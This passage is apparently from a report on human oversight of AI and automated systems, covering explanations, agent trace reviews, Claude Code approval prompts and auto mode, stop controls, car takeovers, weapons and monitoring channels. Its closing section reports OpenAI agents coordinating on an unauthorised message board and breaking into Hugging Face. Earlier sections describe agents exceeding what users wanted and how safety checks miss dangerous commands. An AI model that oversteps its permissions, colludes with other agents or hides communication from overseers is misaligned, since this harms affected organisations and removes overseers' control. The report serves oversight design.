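| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the paper's table, reasoning traces increased acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The table therefore doesn't support the abstract's claim that traces, like one-sided arguments, increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. The advantage of two-sided explanations isn't firmly established either, because each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a gap of seven points could easily be chance. The safest conclusion is that people in every group accepted about half of the wrong answers.

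### Doctors and wrong advice

Doctors know much more about their task than most participants in online experiments, so they might make better use of explanations. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised study that tested this with 457 American clinicians. The clinicians diagnosed the cause of breathing failure from written cases with chest X-rays. They saw some cases without AI, some with predictions from a standard model, and some with predictions from a deliberately biased model. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) gives the example of a model that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older.

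About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. For the biased model, the heatmap could reveal the bias by highlighting something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density.

| AI predictions | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

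These changes are from a starting accuracy of 73.0%. The heatmap's benefit with the biased model was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Most of the lost accuracy was not recovered even though the evidence of bias was on the screen, but the study doesn't prove that heatmaps are useless. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand what the explanation is communicating. When the explanation is a coloured patch on an X-ray, clinicians have to work out for themselves why it matters.

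Written reasoning looks more promising. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who received GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation. This is among the best evidence that showing a system's reasoning can help experts.

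However, GPT-4 was also more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, with 80% of its diagnoses correct compared with 75% for the plain version. The advantage of this format remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for the difference in accuracy. It disappeared when they compared only cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally good or bad in every format, but this excluded the cases where the quality of its help varied most between formats.

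Seeing GPT-4's reasoning also did not clearly help radiologists reject its errors. They followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time with the reasoning. With the plain version, they did so 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the brief text around the diagnosis was accurate. These figures are rough because GPT-4 made only four or five errors per format. A third group received a list of five possible diagnoses and followed a wrong first suggestion at least 63% of the time, which suggests that showing alternatives does not automatically make people more critical.

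*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that when a model gave a biased response, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse. Showing physicians the model's reasoning did not appear to reduce this effect, though the estimates are extremely imprecise.

### Making people think first

People may not read explanations carefully enough to find the errors. Designers can respond with cognitive forcing, which interrupts the habit of accepting an answer at a glance. For example, the interface can delay the machine's answer or ask for the user's own answer first. Users who have already committed to a view are less likely to act on automation bias.

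Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that cognitive forcing reduced reliance on wrong recommendations significantly more than simple explanations did. But people tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it. The benefit was greatest for people who generally enjoy effortful thinking, so the users who most need cognitive forcing may gain the least from it.

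Cognitive forcing can also make people reject good advice. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that it can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. In Schemmer's terms, relative self-reliance goes up and relative AI reliance goes down. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

The checking rule suggests using such interruptions selectively. If the accountant has to write down an answer for every expense, the assistant saves almost no time. The interface could instead require one only when the amount is large or the assistant's confidence is low. This requires a confidence signal that reliably separates the assistant's correct answers from its wrong ones, because a small expense that it gets wrong with high confidence would go through without a pause.

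### Reviewing what an agent did

The user of an AI agent may have to judge dozens of steps as well as the final answer. Magentic-UI, an experimental interface from Microsoft Research, shows these steps as a trace that lists the plan, each action with a reason, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots of the browser. Users can edit the plan, take over the browser, and approve or reject actions when prompted. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether such a trace helps people find errors. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

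In the first study, participants used the standard interface to run three tasks at once. The person and agent together failed in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online basket, five of ten to list tuna recipes, and ten of twelve to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

Most of the errors were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the basket. The participant believed this, but the basket held only two. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

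Participants found the trace long and repetitive, especially when they came back to a task after doing something else. Some changed their minds about what they wanted as they saw partial results. One noticed that a list had only five of six recipes and considered that good enough. An automatic check against the original request could not determine whether such results were acceptable, because the user's standard had changed.

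The researchers then designed three shorter displays. One was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. Another, called Citation, was a written summary with links to screenshots. The third, Specification, listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family were not Washington residents. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, used each display to judge finished answers.

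| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart encouraged this because it showed a sensible sequence of steps but not how the agent had carried them out. The specification directed attention to the result and to what the agent had failed to find. But each display had a different set of three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so some of the difference between displays may come from the tasks.

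For the last study, the researchers combined the requirements and assumptions with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a question mark as unknown, and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard one, and half of the answers were wrong.

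| | Standard interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when the user caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when the user missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With 48 judgements per interface, the gain in accuracy is two more correct judgements. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so both extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers. The new interface helped people find errors faster but did not help them find more, and people who missed an error were more confident that nothing was wrong.

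The ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers added them by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so if that account was wrong about the agent meeting a requirement, the interface still showed a green tick. A user who treated the tick as an independent check would have been mistaken. One participant complained that the ticks made the system look 100% confident.

A study of twelve people is too small to settle these questions. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain. The interval for the effect on users' speed when they caught an error includes no effect, and the interval for the effect on their confidence when they missed one starts at about zero. Participants could also use the web freely, and many repeated the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the interfaces. They knew they were looking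 for errors, were familiar with agents, and had about five minutes per answer. People using agents in everyday life would probably check less.

### When more transparency helps

There are good reasons to want systems to show more of their work. Without the trace, nobody could have discovered that the agent had guessed the youth price. Some studies also find that explanations raise people's accuracy along with their confidence. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions with and without a model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%.

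The larger experiments mostly show that people follow AI advice more often when it comes with an explanation, with little sign that they get better at rejecting wrong advice. If the advice is usually right, this improves the average result, and a designer who looks only at the average will conclude that the explanation works. But a better average is a much weaker reason to add an explanation for an overseer, whose job is to catch the cases where the advice is wrong.

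Feedback may change this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. In those where people received feedback on whether their decisions were right, people and AI together tended to beat either alone, especially when the AI also gave explanations. An explanation may be more useful to someone who has seen which kinds of explanation tend to accompany errors. There were only a few such studies, though, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

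The more useful kinds of transparency seem to give people something they can check. A paragraph arguing that an expense is deductible comes from the same system that may have misread the receipt, so it adds little independent evidence. A link lets the accountant look at the receipt. If the link reduces the cost of a check from £10 to £1, the accountant should check whenever the chance of an error is above 0.2%. A slightly wrong confidence score then does less damage.

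The accountant still has to open the receipt, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rarely clicked the source links a search tool gave them. If the interface shows the relevant line of the receipt beside the answer, the accountant doesn't have to open the file, as long as ordinary software copies the line from it and the model doesn't write it.

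## Controls for approving, interrupting and taking over

A person supervising an AI agent, a car or a weapon may have only seconds to stop it from acting on a mistake. To prevent harm, that person needs awareness of the problem, enough time to respond, a control that works, and a safe state the system can move to. Displays and alarms provide most of the awareness, and the other three depend largely on the controls.

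### What an intervention needs

A person has enough time to prevent a harm only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to use the control + time for the system to respond < time until the harm

Suppose an agent is emailing 3,000 customers a wrong price, at two messages a second. The user takes 20 seconds to notice, 10 to confirm the price is wrong, and 5 to find and press "Stop". The agent then takes another 5 seconds to finish its current batch. By then, 80 customers have received the wrong price. An alert that cut the time to notice from 20 seconds to 5 would spare 30 of them. If the software instead held every message for a minute before sending it, and "Stop" cancelled the held messages, no customer would receive the wrong price.

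Designers can easily overlook the need for a safe state because some machines have an obvious one. A car can usually stop at the side of the road, but software may do damage if it stops halfway through a job. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database and deletes each original as soon as it has copied it. If the user stops it halfway, neither database is complete. The designer can avoid this by having the agent copy everything, check the copy, and only then delete the originals. The user can then stop the agent any time before the deletion and still have a complete database.

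The main controls differ in what happens when the person does nothing:

| Control | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Allows or refuses one action | The system waits |
| Approving a plan | Accepts, edits or rejects a list of intended steps | The system waits |
| Interrupting | Breaks in to correct or redirect the work | The system carries on |
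| Stopping | Ends the work | The system carries on |
| Taking over | Does the task by hand | The system carries on, moves to a safe state or fails |

Approval prompts protect users even when they are away, but users have to answer every prompt, including the hundreds about harmless actions.

### Approving each action

Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code used to ask users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts and explains why the company was replacing most of them with an automated check. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

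A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one prompt in 1,000 concerned a dangerous command, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts. To find out whether users read the prompts, someone has to show them a dangerous command and see whether they reject it.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command when asked to approve it, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. An automated check called auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

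Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows from those figures:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this test, using the testers as well as auto mode would have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that it missed. They caught 6, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise as well.

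People's refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

Anthropic has an interest in these results because it sells Claude Code, and it advertises in the same post that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The test also differed from ordinary work because the testers had no files of their own to lose. The 89% covers only dangerous commands, and a check that blocked everything would score 100%, so the figure means little without the rate of false alarms, which the post doesn't include for this test. An earlier version wrongly blocked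 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, according to the earlier post.

That earlier version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. These cases were probably harder than the test's planted commands, which Anthropic chose to be clearly dangerous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently evaluated auto mode before the August changes. They used deliberately ambiguous cases and found more misses, which they attributed to the different workload.

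The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because a language model graded the harm and users chose their own mode. People doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions by hand.

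The strongest argument against prompting for everything may be that users find ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run some shell commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Many of the rules allowed any command that runs a Python program. Because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere, such a rule gives the agent nearly the same freedom as no checks at all, even though it looks narrow.

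### What an approval prompt should show

Auto mode's mistakes suggest how to write a better prompt. The check is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the check to approve an action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user wrote "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to shared code, the check took this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work.

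A person who sees only a line of code has to make the same judgement with less information. They have to work out what the command does, remember what they asked for, and compare the two. The prompt could put both on the screen:

- You asked: "Clean up old branches."
- The agent wants to delete 14 branches from the shared server.
- Three contain work by other people.
- You can't undo this from here.

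The user can now see that the agent took "clean up" to mean deleting colleagues' work. Ordinary software, not the agent, should supply the number and the warning.

Nobody in Anthropic's test saw a prompt like this, so the 13.6% applies to Claude Code's prompts and may not hold for other designs. But even with better wording, a user who has already seen 50 prompts about harmless branches will probably read the next one less carefully.

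Auto mode still involves people in some decisions. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval, or ends the process if there is no user to ask. This is a sensible use of a person's attention, because repeated blocks suggest that the agent has misunderstood something or is trying to get around a limit. By November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a third-party manual. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

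### Approving a plan

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more closely. This is plausible because users see a plan once, before the work begins, and it describes the proposed work in ordinary language. They can judge it against what they want without knowing what each command does.

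But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. They may prefer another approach, or realise on reading the plan that they left something out of the request. A single command such as "list the files in this folder" gives them little to disagree with. Anthropic didn't plant dangerous steps in plans as it did in prompts, so we can't conclude from its data that people are better at catching danger in a plan.

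Plan approval works well for catching a wrong goal early. If a user wants to archive old customer accounts and the plan includes deleting them, the user can correct the agent before it acts. Plan approval is much less useful for catching a wrong target. The plan "Archive accounts inactive for two years" may be what the user wants, but the agent could still misread a date and archive 4,000 active accounts.

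Approval of a plan also becomes less informative as the agent revises the plan. A designer can address this by having the software enforce the approved plan as a set of limits. The agent can reorder its steps, but it has to ask again before it contacts a new recipient, spends more than the agreed amount or deletes something the plan didn't mention. The user then answers a few prompts about departures from the plan instead of hundreds about actions that follow it.

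### Interrupting

A user who lets an agent act without approval can still watch it and interrupt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the period from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

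Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users are still overseeing the agent, but in a better way.

A less favourable reading is that experienced users supervise less, and that they interrupt a little more because they have given up the other chance to object. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the same figures under a heading saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". These users let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

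Anthropic counts interruptions per turn, which makes it hard to choose between these readings. Suppose a new user's turns contain 10 actions each and an experienced user's contain 30. The new user, interrupting 5% of turns, would interrupt once every 200 actions. The experienced user, interrupting 9% of turns, would interrupt once every 333 actions. The experienced user would therefore interrupt a larger share of turns but correct the agent less often per action. These turn lengths are invented, but experienced users may well give an agent longer tasks.

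The reasons for interrupting are also inconclusive. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which looks like supervision. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when users had received enough help to continue on their own. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these groups. The experienced users are also the people who kept using the product, and they may have differed from the others from the start.

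A better test would plant errors in running sessions, as Anthropic did in approval prompts, and count how many of those errors users stopped in time. The rise from 5% to 9% shows that experienced users still intervene, but it doesn't show how many mistakes they miss.

Interrupting also requires someone to be watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. In the vigilance studies Bainbridge cites, people could keep their attention on a display where little happens for no more than half an hour.

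An agent can reduce this burden by stopping to ask. Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it paused more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking helps when the agent has some signal that it is unsure, but not when it is confidently wrong. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

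### Stopping

By the time a user presses a stop button, an agent may have given work to other agents, put messages in a queue or scheduled a job for midnight. If the button stops only the agent in the window, this other activity continues. The designer therefore has to decide what "Stop" covers, and the software has to enforce the stop instead of merely telling the model to stop.

The interface should also show what happened. The email agent's interface, for example, should display "Stopped: 80 emails sent, 2,920 cancelled" rather than just "Stopped", so that the user can write to the 80 people who received the wrong price.

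Pausing, stopping and undoing are separate functions, and a user in a hurry may confuse them. A pause keeps the agent's work so the agent can continue later. A stop ends the work but leaves its effects in place. Undoing reverses the effects where this is possible. If a user expects a button to undo the agent's actions but it only pauses or stops the agent, the user may leave the problem unfixed. Some agents don't even have a documented way to stop them.

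### Taking over a car

Sometimes stopping isn't enough and a person has to do the task by hand. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers need to take back control from an automated car. The mean was about 2.7 seconds. A car at 120 km/h travels roughly 90 metres in that time.

The average takeover time across studies is a poor guide to how much time a designer should allow, because it is an average of the studies' own averages. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual drivers may have taken much longer. Those drivers matter most for safety, since collisions happen when takeovers are slow. At 120 km/h, a driver who needs six seconds to take over travels 200 metres in that time. The studies with longer average times also tended to have more variation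 between drivers.

Take-over time also depends on the situation. According to *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, average times were shorter in more urgent situations and among drivers who had already experienced a take-over in the experiment. They were also shorter when drivers weren't holding a device or doing a visual task, and when the car alerted them with sound or vibration rather than giving only a visual signal or none. Because urgency affects take-over time, the average partly reflects how quickly drivers thought they had to act, and drivers with plenty of time may look around first.

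Taking the wheel quickly also does not mean driving well afterwards. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang et al., 2025) cites the meta-analysis as showing that drivers with more time take over more slowly but perform better. Martens and Zhang, who both worked on the meta-analysis, describe it as a study of take-over time, not take-over quality. The link with performance is plausible, but the 2.7 seconds measures only how long drivers took to respond, not whether they understood the traffic around them.

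Regulators allow drivers much more time to take over. *UN Regulation No. 157*, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed for extended periods. When such a system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand". If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally has to wait at least ten seconds before starting a manoeuvre to stop. At 120 km/h, it covers about 333 metres in that time, and braking at a steady 4 metres per second squared would take another 139 metres.

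The 120 km/h example applies only to the later version of the rules. The original, in force since January 2021, covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and the later one allows up to 130 km/h, according to *ALKS*, a page by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW. At 60 km/h, a car travels 167 metres in the ten seconds.

UNECE explains that the regulation also requires the car to suspend any on-board display the driver is using for something else as soon as the car issues a transition demand. This removes one visual distraction associated with slower take-overs. The car can't switch off a phone in the driver's hand, which the meta-analysis also associates with slower responses.

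The ten seconds don't guarantee that the driver will be ready to take over. The more important protection is that the system keeps driving while it waits, then moves to a safe state by itself if the driver hasn't taken over. A car that switched off after ten seconds would give the driver the same amount of time but be far more dangerous.

Puscas also describes early studies of automated driving that found a vulnerable area between partial and high automation, where drivers crashed because they thought the car was handling more of the task than it was. A driver who believes this has no reason to prepare to take over. The display therefore has to show whether the person or the car is driving before a take-over demand arrives.

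Most software agents can wait much longer than a car for a person to take over, and their designers should use that advantage. A user who takes over a half-finished tax return needs to see what the agent has finished, what it was doing and what it has already sent, and doesn't have to react within ten seconds. An agent that is bidding in an auction or speaking to a customer on the phone can't wait as long, so it needs a safe default for when its user doesn't answer. For example, it could stop bidding or tell the customer that someone will call back.

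### Ten seconds to stop a missile

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, in separate incidents. Puscas treats them as one incident in her report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). She writes that the system's displays were confusing and sometimes wrong, and that the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. They also lacked training for a system in which people step in only for exceptions.

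The driver in the lane-keeping car and the Patriot crew both have about ten seconds to respond, but the car slows down if the driver does nothing, while the Patriot system fires if the crew does nothing. The crew's failure to notice, understand or decide in time therefore has the same effect as approval.

More time might not have helped much, because the operators had to judge the computer's decision mostly from displays supplied by the same system. A person has good reason to overrule a machine only if they have evidence that the machine lacks or has misread. For an air defence crew, this might be a radio report that a friendly aircraft is returning to base. If that report appears on another screen, the crew has to spend part of the ten seconds finding it.

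One reason to build a weapon that acts unless someone objects is that a real missile may arrive before a crew can approve a response, and the people the system is supposed to protect could die. The choice of default depends on whether firing wrongly or failing to fire is worse, and how often each is likely to happen. When the crew can't examine a target in time, the commander who chose the default has in effect already decided whether to fire.

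A person whose approval is required can still approve a mistake if they have bad information. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air flight 655, a passenger aircraft, for a fighter jet and shot it down on the captain's order. Puscas attributes the error to a poorly designed display and to too much confidence in the ship's Aegis combat system.

Adding explanations to the display can make the time pressure worse, because some tools for explaining an AI system's output may increase the workload just when the operator has the least time to read. Puscas asks what an operator should do when told that a target is 87% likely to be legitimate. The operator would still have to decide whether 87% is enough and what might account for the other 13%.

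### What training can do

A control works only for someone who knows when and how to use it. Puscas cites a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who concluded from experience with automated weapons that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The crew may have an override switch, but they don't know enough to recognize when the system is wrong.

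Operators need training in how the system behaves as well as in how to use its controls. Puscas recommends teaching them how far the system can act alone, how its behaviour changes between environments, and where it is most vulnerable or uncertain. Operators who move to a new interface also tend to fall back on their mental model of the old one, so training has to address those habits. All of this is harder when the system continues to learn after the operator's training.

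Even good training has limits. Some people are better than others at staying alert, but Puscas reports that error rates still rise the longer people spend on repetitive or supervisory work. Designers can add prompts that ask operators to check the system's status or search for particular objects. Mica Endsley, an expert Puscas interviewed, thinks the real answer is to give people meaningful tasks.

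The same problem could affect a company that gives an employee 20 agents to supervise and a button to stop each of them. An employee who has never practised stopping an agent may not know what will happen to its half-finished work, and so may hesitate. They could find out by rehearsing in a test environment, where the designer could also check whether the button works.

### Matching the control to the action

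Designers can choose a control by considering how quickly the harm would occur and whether anyone could undo it:

| | A person can respond in time | A person can't respond in time |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Let the system act, with options to interrupt and undo | Let the system act within limits, and review its work later |
| Hard to undo | Require approval of the specific action | Delay the action, block it by default or set strict limits beforehand |

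Asking for approval only when an action is hard to undo would remove most prompts. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions on its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate is rough because Claude classified the actions and couldn't always tell whether they were real or simulated.

Fewer prompts wouldn't make people reliable reviewers. Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands. An automated check should therefore examine irreversible actions too, and approving the few that reach a person should take more than a click. To approve deleting a database, for example, the user might have to type its name. This is a form of cognitive forcing, and users are less likely to do it from habit if they rarely see it.

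Some actions can be undone only for a limited time. A deleted file is easy to restore until the backup expires, and a refund is easy to cancel until the bank pays it. Designers can often extend that period. A recycle bin makes deletion reversible for 30 days, and a delay on outgoing email gives the user a minute to stop a message. These changes are useful because they don't require the user to be faster or more attentive.

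Plan approval suits long tasks with mostly reversible steps, because it can reveal a misunderstanding before the agent spends hours acting on it. Taking over makes sense when the person can still do the task well and the system can hold a safe state until they are ready. It is a poor last resort for someone who hasn't done the task for years.

A weapon that has to respond within seconds leaves its operators little time to approve, interrupt or take over its actions. Governments discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations have noted that there may always be a point after which nobody can intervene. A commander can still decide beforehand which kinds of target the system may attack, in which area and for how long. If friendly aircraft will be crossing that area and the crew can't reliably recognise them within ten seconds, the commander can keep the system from firing automatically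 until the aircraft have passed.

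## What happens when there is no interface or monitoring channel

A stop button doesn't help someone who doesn't know that anything is wrong. Anyone who isn't watching a system live depends on a monitoring channel, the path that carries information about the running system to a person who can act on it. The channel can be a stream of live alerts or a log that an employee reads the next morning.

Suppose an online shop has an agent that adjusts prices day and night. One evening it misreads a supplier's file and offers a £400 camera for £40. A person can correct this through the channel only if six links hold:

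| Link | What has to happen | What oversight loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Software writes down the price change | Nobody can find the mistake in the log, even if they look for it |
| Delivery | The record reaches the place where staff look | The evidence sits on a server that nobody opens |
| Display | A screen shows the change in a form people understand | Staff see "update OK" instead of the new price |
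| Reader | A particular person looks at the screen | The warning stays there all night |
| Control | That person can pause the agent or restore the price | The person can only watch, or search for a colleague with the authority |
| Return path | The person sees whether the correction worked | The agent may change the price back without anyone knowing |

Improving one link does little while another is missing. A clearer dashboard won't help at 3 a.m. if everyone who could read it is asleep. A missing reader is easier to remedy than a missing log, because someone can still read a log a week later, but nobody can recover what the software never recorded.

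As with the inactive alert on the 737 MAX, people may not realise that a channel is broken, because an empty list of problems looks the same whether the agent made no mistakes or the records never arrived.

### How far an agent gets before anyone looks

A slow channel lets an agent do a great deal unobserved:

unreviewed actions = actions per minute × minutes until someone looks

If the pricing agent takes 20 actions a minute and an employee checks its log once a day, the agent takes 20 × 60 × 24 = 28,800 actions between checks. A fault that begins just after a check can affect nearly all of them. If a fault begins at a random moment and spoils every action from then on, it affects 14,400 actions on average before the next check.

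| Time until someone looks | Actions taken |
|---|---|
| One day | 28,800 |
| One hour | 1,200 |
| Five minutes | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 10 |

At five seconds per action, the employee would need 40 hours to read a single day's log of 28,800 actions. Reading 200 actions chosen at random is more realistic and would take about 17 minutes. If 1% of the day's actions were wrong, the employee would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one of them. If only ten were wrong, the chance would be about 7%. Random checks are therefore likely to miss rare faults, however serious, even when they catch common ones.

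People given an oversight task often try to read everything. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes four workshops in which 12 people with grading experience oversaw an AI system that had marked students' tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the system's mark, which they found inefficient and frustrating. Afterwards they proposed concentrating on certain answers, such as those with no points or full points, or those of students who had narrowly failed. One wanted to start with the answers the system was least confident about. The workshops didn't test whether these approaches would catch more errors, but they would at least direct the limited time to answers where a mistake seems likely or would hurt a student most.

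### What developers document about their agents

Staufer, Feng and colleagues, in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined the documentation of 30 prominent agents. Twelve were chat applications, five worked mainly through a browser or a device's screen, and 13 were business platforms for building agents. Several of the findings concern the links of a monitoring channel:

| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
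|---|---|
| Detailed trace of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summary of the reasoning, without a detailed trace of tool use | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit | 12 |
| Documented way to pause or stop | 20 |
| No documented way to stop | 4 |
| Browser agents that users can't easily steer once started | 2 |

Users can learn from a usage-limit notice how much they have used an agent, but not what it did. With the two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity Comet, a user may watch the agent make a mistake and have no easy way to redirect it before it finishes. The four agents with no documented way to stop them were Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n.

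Some business platforms offer only a way to stop all agents at once or to withdraw the whole deployment. An employee who suspects that one agent is misbehaving must decide whether the suspicion justifies halting all the others, and may wait for more evidence. On six of the platforms, an event such as a new email can also start an agent that works with no person involved, so nobody has a reason to be at the screen when it begins.

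These figures describe documentation, and an undocumented feature may still exist. Staufer and colleagues read public material and sometimes tried a demo, but they ran no experiments. Their entries use "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they confirmed that the feature was absent, but the totals don't separate the two. Only four of the 30 agents' developers sent substantive comments on a draft. The reverse error is also possible, because an agent with a documented stop button counts as having one even if the button works badly.

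According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the entries describe the products as of 31 December 2025. Agents change fast, and Anthropic, for example, replaced most of Claude Code's approval prompts eight months after that date. The Index is therefore better evidence of what a customer could have learned before choosing an agent than of what today's agents can do. What customers could learn still matters, because someone who can't find out how to stop an agent is hardly better off in an emergency than someone whose agent has no stop function.

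### What OpenAI could see before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These counts come from an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

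OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describe several earlier signs of trouble. Together with OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, they show what the company could see and how it responded:

| Date | What OpenAI could see | What its staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance of this did not reach the leaders who later handled the July incident |
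| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the message board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 4–5 July | The internal service that held the board failed, and staff noticed unusual activity | They fixed known weaknesses and rebuilt the service, which also erased the board, then resumed the evaluations |
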